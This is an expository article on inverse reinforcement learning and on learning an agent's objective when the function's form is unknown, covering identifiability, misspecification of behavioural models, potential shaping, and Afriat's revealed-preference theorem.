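# Learning an agent's objective when its functional form is unknown

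## What it means not to know the form of an objective

An *objective* is the function that an agent acts to maximise. Economists try to infer objectives from purchases and bids, transport planners from journeys, and roboticists from demonstrations of a task. They usually start by assuming a formula, such as a weighted sum of known quantities, and then use the behaviour to estimate the weights. Often, though, nobody knows the formula, and the researcher has to learn the shape of the function as well as the numbers in it. That shape (linear, quadratic, a step, a small program) is the objective's *functional form*. An objective that scores outcomes is usually called a *utility*, and one that scores the steps of a sequence is usually called a *reward*.

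### A commuter and an observer

A commuter drives to work by one of two roads. The toll road takes 30 minutes and costs €4. The free road takes 45 minutes. An observer who has a record of her trips assumes that she minimises

cost = w × minutes + v × euros

and wants to know the ratio w/v, which is what a minute is worth to her. Each choice puts a bound on it. If she takes the free road, then fifteen minutes are worth less than €4 to her, or less than €16 an hour. If the toll varies, and she pays €3 but refuses €4, her time is worth between €12 and €16 an hour. A weighted sum of this kind is the textbook starting point in transport research. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of the field, accept that it can yield a meaningful value of time, but only if the utility function and the list of available routes are right.

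Suppose the observer's utility function has the wrong form. The commuter has to be at her desk by nine, and any arrival before nine is equally good. When she leaves at 8:10, both roads get her there in time, so she doesn't pay the €4 toll. When she leaves at 8:20, the free road would get her there at 9:05, so she pays. The observer infers that she values her time at less than €16 an hour on the early days and more than €16 an hour on the late days, and no single value fits both. If she leaves early and late equally often, and the observer allows for some randomness in her choices, the best estimate is exactly €16, and the observer attributes the variation to chance. Then the toll rises to €6. The fitted formula predicts that she will now mostly take the free road, but she keeps paying whenever she leaves at 8:20, because she cares about arriving on time.

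A record that contains only 8:10 departures is even more misleading. The formula fits it perfectly, but the data contain no evidence of how much she would give up to avoid arriving at 9:05.

Strict indifference before nine is a simplification, but the jump at nine is realistic. *Simulating Travel Reliability* (Noland, Small and colleagues, 1997) drew on a survey of more than 700 commuters in the Los Angeles region and found that they moderately disliked arriving early, more strongly disliked arriving late, and attached a further, substantial fixed penalty to being late at all.

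The observer can also go wrong by leaving out something the commuter cares about. Perhaps the toll road crosses a high bridge that frightens her, so she takes the free road even when the toll drops to €1. An observer who records only minutes and euros will conclude that an hour of her time is worth less than €4. A more complex function of minutes and euros would not correct this error, because the data don't include the bridge.

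### Parameters, form and behavioural model

Three different things may be unknown here, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The *parameters* are the numbers in the formula. In *Recovering Scheduling Preferences in Dynamic Departure Time Models*, Yang, Giardina and colleagues (2025) study a problem where only the parameters are unknown. They assume that each traveler minimizes travel time plus a penalty for each minute early or a different penalty for each minute late, and they estimate how the penalties and desired arrival times vary across a population. Their method recovered the parameters accurately for simulated commuters.

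Yang and colleagues' formula differs in functional form from the one Noland and colleagues estimated, which has a jump at the desired arrival time. No setting of the per-minute penalties turns the first formula into the second. A steep enough penalty could imitate the jump for someone who is one minute late, but it would then make the penalty for being half an hour late far too large. More data of the same kind will make the estimated penalties more precise but won't correct the error of leaving out the jump.

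The *behavioural model* is the assumed rule that turns an objective into actions. This rule might be perfect optimisation, but a common alternative is that the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning she chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its value). The higher β is, the more reliably she picks the better action. If the free road is better by one unit, she takes it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3.

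The choice of behavioural model can change the inferred objective. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a traveller who can take a direct train or a route with several changes, which is slightly faster if she makes every connection and slower if she misses one. Suppose the route with changes is faster on average, but she takes the direct train. An observer who assumes she optimises perfectly must infer that she also likes direct trains, while one who assumes that people avoid plans that are sensitive to mistakes can still infer that she only wants to arrive soon.

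An error in one part of a model can also distort the estimate of another part. In the nine o'clock example, the formula was wrong, and the error showed up in the estimate as randomness in the commuter's behaviour.

### The formal vocabulary

The *candidate class* is the set of objectives that a learner can consider. The observer's class contains every weighted sum of minutes and euros, but not the nine o'clock threshold or the bridge.

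The standard framework for choices made step by step is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. For the commuter, the states could be road segments, the actions turns at junctions, and the reward for each step the negative of the time and money she spends on it. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a large MDP built from the GPS traces of taxis in Porto, with 292,604 road segments as states and 594,933 turns as actions. The choice of states already restricts the candidate class, since a reward attached to road segments cannot express "before nine" unless the state also includes the time.

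*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function of an MDP from behaviour in it. For the commuter, that means working back from her turns to what she wants from the trip. The first formal statement came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the behaviour was optimal and worked out the set of all rewards that would make it so. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer from 2018, sets out their condition. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent acts as observed, Pₐ the matrix when she takes some other action a instead, I the identity matrix, and R the list of rewards, one for each state. Her behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a,

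(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she can expect starting from each state if she carries on as before. The inequality requires her own action to lead to states that are, on average, at least as good as those the alternative would lead to.

Many rewards meet this condition. The reward that is zero everywhere meets it, because it makes every route a commuter could take optimal. Multiplying a solution by a positive number, or adding two solutions, gives another solution. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and a lack of data does not cause it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

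To select a single reward, Ng and Russell added their own preferences. They favoured rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and rewards that are zero in most states. These are sensible tie-breakers, and they reduce the computation to an easy linear program, but nothing about the commuter implies that her real reward has either property. For large problems, they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a state, such as a car's average speed. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assumed a linear combination of known features, and this became the convention that much later work tried to relax.

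The *feasible set* contains all the objectives that are consistent with the behaviour under the assumed behavioural model. For the perfectly optimising commuter, this is every function that ranks the road she took at least as high as the road she didn't take, on every recorded morning. An objective is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, and *partially identifiable* if they would only narrow it to a set. For example, if the toll is always €4, the observer can learn only whether the commuter values her time at more or less than €16 an hour, however many mornings they observe.

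*Misspecification* means that the truth lies outside what the learner assumes, either in its candidate class or in its behavioural model. The frightening bridge is an example of a wrong candidate class. The behavioural model is wrong if, for example, a commuter takes the free road out of habit, without comparing anything. Skalse and Abate study this second kind, and prove that even a mild error about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

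An observer can face non-identifiability without misspecification, or the reverse. Suppose the observer's formula weighs minutes against euros. If the commuter does weigh them this way but the toll is always €4, the formula is right but the data can't determine its parameters. If the toll varies but the commuter cares only about arriving by nine, the formula is wrong, though the data may still determine a single best-fitting parameter value.

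A *mechanism* is the rules that turn agents' actions into outcomes and payments, such as an auction format or a bonus scheme. For the commuter, the mechanism is the toll schedule. Whoever controls it can change her behavior while her objective stays the same.

### Four responses to an unknown form

One response is to allow a wider class of reward functions. Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replace the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, so that the reward can depend nonlinearly on its inputs. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), which studies choices like the commuter's, uses deep learning to let the reward depend on context and compares linear with nonlinear models of drivers' routes. Given the time as an input, a flexible learner could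 learn the jump at nine. It still could not learn the bridge's effect unless one of its inputs served as a proxy for the bridge.

A wider class of functions is more likely to contain the true objective, but more of its members fit the same data. In the example of the commuter who pays €3 and refuses €4, assume she left at 8:10 both times. If her objective is a weighted sum, those two choices show that she values her time at between €12 and €16 an hour, which helps a great deal in predicting her choice between any two roads. If her objective could be any function of arrival time and money, they show only that she prefers arriving at 8:40 for €3 to arriving at 8:55 for nothing, and prefers the latter to arriving at 8:40 for €4. They don't show whether she would pay to avoid arriving at 9:05. Choosing among the functions that fit requires something other than the data, perhaps an assumption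 that the function is smooth or simple, or that she never prefers a later arrival.

Tran and colleagues give the example of a traveller who avoids a toll road. She might dislike the price, have to reach a school by a fixed time, have no car available, lack information about the road, or be avoiding congestion caused by other drivers. The GPS record might also have a gap. An unrestricted reward can fit the data whichever of these six explanations is true. This does little harm if the observer only wants to predict next week's trips on the same roads at the same tolls, but the explanations imply different behaviour once the toll changes.

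A researcher can write down several narrow classes instead of one very wide one and choose among them by how well they fit the data, usually with some penalty for complexity. For the commuter, a reasonable list would be a weighted sum, a per-minute penalty for lateness and a threshold at nine. A few weeks of mixed 8:10 and 8:20 departures would count against the weighted sum, but a steep enough per-minute penalty predicts the same choices as the threshold on those mornings. Mornings when she leaves at 8:40 would distinguish the two. Both roads would then make her late, so she would keep her €4 if she had a threshold, but pay it to arrive fifteen minutes earlier if she had a steep per-minute penalty. This method works only if the right formula is on the list.

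A more cautious learner checks whether any candidate objective fits. Suppose the commuter turns down a €1 toll that would save her fifteen minutes, and the next day pays €10 to save five. The first choice implies that her time is worth less than €4 an hour, and the second that it is worth more than €120. The learner can conclude that its class of objectives is missing something, instead of averaging the two values. A robot might do the same when no objective it knows explains a person's corrections, though ordinary human inconsistency looks much the same as a missing objective.

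The remaining response is to adapt directly to the agent's behavior without recovering its objective. A city that wants fewer cars on the toll road can raise the toll by 50 cents, count the cars, and repeat, without knowing whether drivers care about travel time, punctuality or bridges. But the city learns little this way about what drivers will do if a third road opens.

### Why the problem matters for AI alignment

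AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One proposal, most closely associated with Stuart Russell, is for machines to learn human values from what people do, using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay republished in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, consider this approach promising but argue that misspecification is its weak point. Nobody observes values directly, so a learner can only check its predictions against recorded actions, and a badly wrong account of someone's values may predict those actions very well.

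Their simplest example is a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal would be right every time if it were perfect, but small errors about how the task leads to the goal can push its accuracy below 99%, making the wrong model more accurate. The mistake becomes apparent when a shortcut to the goal appears and the wrong model predicts that she will ignore it.

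A second example shows that having the right formula for the reward does not protect against a wrong behavioural model. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to this sequence. Both had the correct form for her reward, with one unknown number for how much she cares about finishing. The first assumed that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave near-certainty that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she did finish, the estimate rose only to about where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as a great deal of noise. The second allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards disproportionate weight, and it never yielded confidence that she did not care. The example is constructed, and Alice behaves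 as the second model describes.

A model that captures less of the underlying mechanism can predict better than one that captures more. Steinhardt and Evans give an example from language modelling, where models that treated text as a chain of words predicted it better than models built on the tree structure that linguists describe. They use it to answer an objection they find reasonable, that someone working towards an exam studies differently from someone who enjoys studying, so a model with the true goal should better predict the details of their behaviour. How often a model with less of the mechanism would predict better for human goals is an open question.

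Better data would help less with their last case. Bob smokes, and would go on smoking even if a perfect treatment for addiction existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behavior in a wide range of circumstances, but most people would still hesitate to say that he values it. Even an endless series of experiments would not enable a standard IRL algorithm to identify his values, because the difficulty is deciding what should count as a value.

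People face the same problem when they try to infer a machine's objective. Developers choose the reward that trains an AI system, but they have to infer what the trained system pursues, largely from what it does. An auditor who has seen a system behave well in many tests may be in the same position as the observer who has only ever seen the commuter leave at 8:10, because several objectives fit the evidence and differ only in situations that the tests did not include. Unlike the observer, the auditor can put the machine into situations of his own choosing, thousands of times. But he has less reason to trust any particular behavioural model, because what people know about human error and habit may not apply to a machine.

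## Reward functions that behaviour cannot tell apart

Suppose a single agent acts in a known MDP, and an observer knows the behavioural model and the agent's whole *policy*, meaning the probability with which it takes each action in each state. This is more than any real observer could hope to know. The reward is unknown and may be any function of the state, the action and the next state. Many rewards are still consistent with the policy. Researchers have worked out which ones, and some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless.

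### Two rewards for the same corridor

A corridor has three squares in a row, labelled A, B and G. From A, an agent can stay or step to B. From B, it can stay, step back to A or step into G, where the episode ends. Entering G gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to walk straight to G, which gives a discounted return of 1 from B and 0.9 from A.

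*Potential shaping*, a recipe that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, turns this reward into a different one. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (zero for final states) and sets

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

If Φ(B) is 2 and Φ is zero elsewhere, the reward for the step from A to B is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and the reward for the step from B to G is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1.

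| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 1.8 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −0.2 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 |
| B to G | 1 | −1 |

The best policy under the rewards in the right-hand column is still to walk straight to G, although someone who saw only that column might guess that the agent likes arriving at B and dislikes G. From B, entering G immediately gives a reward of −1. Staying at B forever gives −0.2 a step, for a discounted total of −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2. Waiting one step before entering G gives −0.2 − 0.9 = −1.1, and going back to A and returning to B before entering G gives −1.19.

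The reason is a cancellation. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) on the first step and γ × (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) on the second. The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and so do the terms for every later state, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore lowers the value of every plan that starts at B by exactly 2, and cannot change which plan is best. (In a game, a payment that depends only on what the other players do has no effect on a player's choices, for much the same reason.)

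The gaps in value between plans also stay the same. Under both rewards, entering G from B is better than waiting a step by 0.1 and better than going back by 0.19. A Boltzmann-rational agent at B with β = 10 will therefore enter G 66% of the time, wait 24% of the time and go back 10% of the time under either reward.

### Which rewards remain possible

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides a general framework for this kind of ambiguity. It treats a data source as a function f from a reward to something an observer can see, such as a policy. Two rewards belong to the same group if f has the same output for both. With unlimited data, a learner can identify the right group but not the right reward within it. A use of the reward, such as computing the best policy for a robot, is also a function,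 g. The data are good enough for that use if any two rewards with the same output under f also have the same output under g, because then every reward in the group gives the same result.

For an agent that acts optimally, the groups are very large. Assume that it takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Then a reward R₂ is in the same group as R if there is a function Ψ on the states such that, for every state s and action a,

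E[R₂ + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R. Here E is the expected value, and Ψ is how much each state is worth under R₂. The condition requires the same actions to come out best, but it doesn't restrict how much worse the others are. Standing still in B might cost 50, for example, and an optimal agent would behave no differently, because it never stands still in B.

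A Boltzmann-rational agent does sometimes stand still in B, and if the penalty for that were 50, the observer would notice how rarely it happened. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if β is known, the only changes to the reward that leave such an agent's policy the same are potential shaping and *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's expected reward. They prove the same for an agent that maximises *causal entropy*, meaning that it values some randomness in its actions as well as reward.

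As an example of redistribution, suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that a step from B towards G succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in B. If the reward is 1 for entering G and 0 for slipping, the expected reward for the step is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if the reward is −1 for entering G and 8 for slipping, since 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 8 = 0.8. An agent rewarded for reaching G and an agent rewarded for slipping will therefore act identically on this floor, whether they are optimal or noisy.

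An observer can learn more from an agent that makes mistakes, and similarly from a person who makes mistakes when comparing pairs of short stretches of behaviour. If she errs more often when the two stretches are close in value, following the Boltzmann formula, then unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. If she never errs, they show only which stretch is better, not by how much. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on her errors following exactly the assumed formula.

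In practice, an observer usually sees an agent's trajectories and has to infer the policy from them. This makes little difference for a Boltzmann-rational agent, which eventually tries every action in every state it can reach. But an optimal agent that always starts at B never visits A, so the observer learns only that the reward for staying in A is too low to make going there worthwhile. That reward could be any value below about 0.11 per step.

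### When the ambiguity does harm

Someone who only wants the best policy for the same corridor can ignore this ambiguity. All the rewards that fit an optimal agent's full policy have the same best policies, and the group of rewards that fits a Boltzmann-rational agent is smaller still. Error-free comparison is the notable exception among the data sources that Skalse and colleagues consider, because it shows which outcome is better but not by how much. When outcomes are random, the best policy depends on the size of that difference, which also determines an agent's attitude to risk.

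The ambiguity can do harm if whoever uses the reward can't find the best policy and settles for a decent one. Suppose a policy moves from A to B and then waits there half the time. Under the original reward, its value from A is 0.82, far better than the value of 0 for staying in A forever. With a penalty of 50 for standing still in B, its value falls to about −40. Both rewards fit an optimal agent's behaviour, but they rank these two policies in opposite orders.

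Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. We can therefore infer the whole ranking from the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent, but only which policies are optimal from that of an optimal agent.

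A change of environment can do more damage. Suppose someone dries the corridor floor. An agent that wants to reach G still goes there, but one that enjoys slipping now gets −1 for entering G and has no chance of the 8, so it stays away. A learner that trained on the wet floor could have inferred either reward. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give an action any expected reward in the new environment. The result requires rewards that can depend on the next state, because a reward that depends only on the state and the action cannot be redistributed across next states.

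Watching the agent in several environments can narrow down its possible reward functions. An observer who saw it on both the wet and the dry floor could tell whether its reward function favoured slipping. Skalse and Abate credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch with showing that combining environments reduces the ambiguity for an entropy-maximising agent whose reward depends on the state and the action. They also report that Metelli and colleagues extended this analysis in 2023 to environments with constraints.

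The ambiguity from potential shaping is harder to remove when the reward can depend on the next state. The cancellation in the corridor did not depend on the transition probabilities, so R and R′ lead to the same policy on any floor. They lead to different policies if the discount factor γ is changed to 0.5. An agent with reward R still walks to G, but an agent with reward R′ walks to B and stays there, because a penalty of 0.2 per step then adds up to only 0.4. An observer could therefore learn more from two agents with different discount factors than from one, if she knew those discount factors and knew that the agents had the same reward.

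### When the planner is unknown too

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the behavioural model, but nobody knows the right one for people. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this model a *planner*. It is a function p that maps a reward function R to a policy, and it represents all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

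Whatever R is, such a pair exists, because p can be the planner that returns π for every reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all. Here are some explanations of an agent that walks to G:

- It wants to reach G and plans well.
- It wants nothing, and its planner returns "walk to G" whatever the reward is.
- It gets 1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and it greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
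- It gets −1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and it takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- It loses 1 by entering G, and it plans perfectly to get the worst result it can.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three in the middle *degenerate*. The last explanation in the list comes from a construction that works for any planner p. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is the observed policy. Every explanation of an agent therefore has a counterpart in which the agent wants the opposite and is anti-rational.

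This is worse than the ambiguity in the corridor, because observing the agent in more environments won't necessarily help. A planner that ignores its reward can reproduce the agent's behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show how badly a machine could do by applying a theorem of Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever policy a machine follows on a person's behalf, some reward makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. A machine that can't rule out any reward therefore can't rule out regret this large.

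### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

An obvious reply is that most of these explanations are absurd and that a sensible learner would prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this by measuring the complexity K of an object as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Anyone who has a pair (p, R) can obtain π by applying p to R, which takes one short extra instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. And anyone who has π can build the degenerate pairs with another short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and return π". Writing p_π for the planner that always returns π, this means that

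K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair that fits, where c is a small constant. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. The mirror image of the right pair is about as simple as the right pair, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

All of this is proved for programming languages in which those instructions are short. Someone could invent a language that encodes the right pair as a single symbol and needs an enormous program for everything else. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but a learner would have to already know the right pair to choose this one.

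Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Part of their case is that human biases are very detailed. In an experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a correct planner would have to get such differences right. But π already contains those details, so the question is whether the right pair requires anything more. They argue that it does, because people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and can change with the order of the questions. A pair that agrees with someone's judgement then contains information about the person judging as well as the person acting.

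The conjecture seems weakest for agents that plan well. In a maze with a million squares, the shortest description of a good policy is probably something like "take the shortest path to the exit", which contains a planner and a goal. The sensible pair of planner and goal is then about as simple as any other, so a preference for simplicity no longer counts against it.

Simplicity might still fail to pick out the sensible pair. A learner that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would treat a ten-bit difference as odds of about a thousand to one, so a few extra instructions could matter a lot. But whether they count against the sensible pair or its mirror image would depend on which is shorter to write in the language used, "choose the best" or "choose the worst", and that has nothing to do with the agent.

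Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising long running times counts against the greedy planner, which must recompute π for each action it considers, but not against the planner that ignores its reward. A small modification lets the greedy planner avoid the penalty too. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that others could divide the complexity in any proportion. The mirror image of the right pair would also meet this requirement.

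A more promising reply is to use evidence other than actions. In one example, a poker player with a strong hand calls. She may want her opponent's money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These rewards are exact opposites, and her call fits both. An observer who could inspect the procedure in her head might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from his manner, but would first have to work out what each part of the procedure represents.

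People nevertheless constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, such as beliefs about what counts as a mistake, that they could not have learned from observation alone. A machine would need such assumptions too. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Shah and colleagues (2019) found it difficult, without prior knowledge, to learn people's biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks. So a learner has to start with an assumption about the planner, and it matters how wrong that assumption can be.

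### How wrong the behavioural model can be

Skalse and Abate worked out in 2023 which errors in the behavioural model still let a learner with unlimited data infer a good enough reward. If the learner only needs a reward with the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for any agent that takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of its mistakes.

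If the learner needs the right ranking of all policies, a learner using the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β. That error is harmless because β always multiplies the value of an action. A learner that assumes β = 5 when the true value is 10 will infer a reward of 2 for G instead of 1, and doubling the reward does not change the ranking. Similarly, a learner that models the agent as entropy-maximising can be wrong only about the weight on randomness. A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if its model is wrong in any way.

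None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose the agent in the corridor has reward R′ and a discount factor of 0.5, so that it walks to B and stays there. A learner that assumes 0.9 must conclude that the agent likes being in B, because an agent with reward R′ and a discount factor of 0.9 would have gone on to G. If the learner then plans for the agent with a discount factor of 0.9, it will keep the agent in B, even though the true reward would favour G. Skalse and Abate find this surprising, since researchers typically choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and often have no good way to check it.

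People may not have a single discount factor. Exponential discounting reduces value by the same proportion for every step of delay. Much behavioural research suggests that people discount more nearly *hyperbolically*, for instance by dividing the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + t. The first step of delay then halves the reward's value, while the tenth reduces it by only about 9%.

Potential shaping no longer cancels under this kind of discounting, because cancellation requires the proportion to be the same at every step. At B, a hyperbolic agent with reward R goes straight to G, since 1 now is better than ½ later. With reward R′, entering G now is worth −1, while waiting a step and then entering is worth −0.2 − ½ = −0.7, so the agent waits. One step later it faces the same choice, and unless it foresees this, it will wait forever while always intending to leave soon. This is procrastination,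 as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of someone who puts off writing a tedious paper. A learner that assumed exponential discounting would probably conclude that the agent liked B. Evans and colleagues have built learners that infer such biases together with preferences, but the designer has to specify which biases to consider.

Knowing something about the form of the reward can remove the problem. If only one transition gives any reward, as under the original reward in the corridor, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so being wrong about it does no harm. Most restrictions are less helpful. For example, Skalse and Abate find that their results are largely the same if the reward has to be linear in known features.

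These theorems require an exact match. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a nearly correct behavioural model does not in general guarantee a nearly correct reward. They use a distance between rewards that is 0 if the two rank all policies alike and can be as large as 1. For any behavioural model in which small changes to the reward cause small changes to the policy, including the Boltzmann model, there are rewards at a distance of almost 1 that lead to almost identical policies.

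In the corridor, an agent that gains 0.001 by entering G and one that loses 0.001 want opposite things, but with β = 10 they enter G from B 33.4% and 33.1% of the time. A tiny error in the observed frequencies is enough to get the sign of the reward wrong.

An observer could reasonably rule out this example by refusing to draw conclusions about agents that care little where they end up. But she can't exclude such agents just by requiring all rewards to have the same overall size, because potential shaping can add large numbers to a reward without affecting behaviour. The theorem also covers that case.

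### More optimistic results

Hong and colleagues are more hopeful, although they begin with a similar negative result. For any dataset from a problem with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived because it changes the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, so very similar actions remain much less likely.

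To exclude such cases, they assume that the policy is *strongly log-concave* in the reward's parameters θ. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. Under this assumption,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* is the true parameter vector, θ̃ is the estimate, π* is the human's policy, π̃ is the assumed policy and c measures how strong the log-concavity is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The average is over the states that the human visits. As the model of the human improves, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion.

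They also bound the divergence that results from particular mistakes. If the learner assumes a discount factor γ̃ and the human's is γ*, it is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. A similar bound covers wrong beliefs about the transition probabilities. These bounds can be very loose. With three actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula gives 30, which would allow the model to underestimate the probability of typical actions by a factor of about ten trillion.

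The experiments are more informative about realistic errors. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth θ. Each step had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer θ. When the person underestimated this randomness or was too short-sighted, the error in the learner's estimate of θ grew gradually with the size of the bias.

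Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern in the video game Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad. They also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and blended it, in increasing proportions, into the learner's model of a near-optimal player. The estimate of the landing pad's position improved as the imitation's share grew. This is encouraging, but blending moves the model straight towards how the players actually behave, and real progress in understanding human psychology may be less direct.

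Larger errors in the behavioural model can make reward inference much worse. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases in random MDPs and a driving task, and compared a learner that knew the person's bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann-rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than any difference between biases did. In one grid world, a short-sighted person headed for a nearby reward because she couldn't see a better one further away, and the Boltzmann learner inferred that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. However, Hong and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that a learner that knows the type of irrationality can learn more from an irrational person than from an optimal one.

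Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' analysis for several reasons. It assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. It relies on log-concavity without establishing whether this usually holds. And it measures error as the numerical distance between rewards, which can be large for two rewards that rank all policies in the same order and small for two that rank them in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and describe a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

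Much of the disagreement arises from different assumptions about what the learner is given at the start. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner was given the form of the reward and had to estimate one number, such as the value of the goal. Potential shaping can't mislead such a learner, because no value of θ turns a reward for reaching the goal into something like R′. Skalse and Abate's most pessimistic results apply when the reward can be almost any function. A moderately wrong model of human behaviour may therefore be good enough to estimate a few parameters of a known formula, but there is much less reason to trust it when the formula is also unknown.

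## Allowing almost any function: revealed preference, Gaussian processes and kernels

A learner that doesn't know the form of an objective can consider nearly every function and keep those that fit the data. Economists have done this with shoppers since the 1960s, using *revealed preference*, the principle that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another likes the first at least as much.

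### Afriat's theorem

Suppose an observer has records of several shopping trips. On trip k the shopper faces prices p_k and buys the basket x_k. Both are lists with one number for each good, and p_k·x_k is the amount she spends. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some increasing, concave utility function explains every trip exactly when there are numbers u_k and positive numbers λ_k, one of each per trip, such that for every pair of trips j and k

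u_j ≤ u_k + λ_k p_k·(x_j − x_k)

A utility is *concave* if its slope never increases along a straight line, so that each extra kilo of a good adds no more than the last one did. The number u_k is the utility of basket x_k, and λ_k is the utility that one more euro would have brought on trip k. A concave function never rises above its tangents, so u_j can't exceed the height at x_j of the tangent at x_k. If the shopper chose the best basket she could afford, the last euro she spent on each good brought her the same utility, λ_k. The tangent then rises by λ_k for every euro's worth of goods at trip k's prices, so its height at x_j is the right-hand side of the inequality.

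Suppose apples cost €1 a kilo and pears €2 on the first trip, and the prices are the other way round on the second. A shopper buys 6 kilos of apples and 2 of pears on the first trip, then 2 of apples and 6 of pears on the second. She spends €10 each time. At either trip's prices, the other trip's basket would have cost €14, so the two inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 4λ₂

Setting both u's to 10 and both λ's to 1 satisfies them, so her choices pass.

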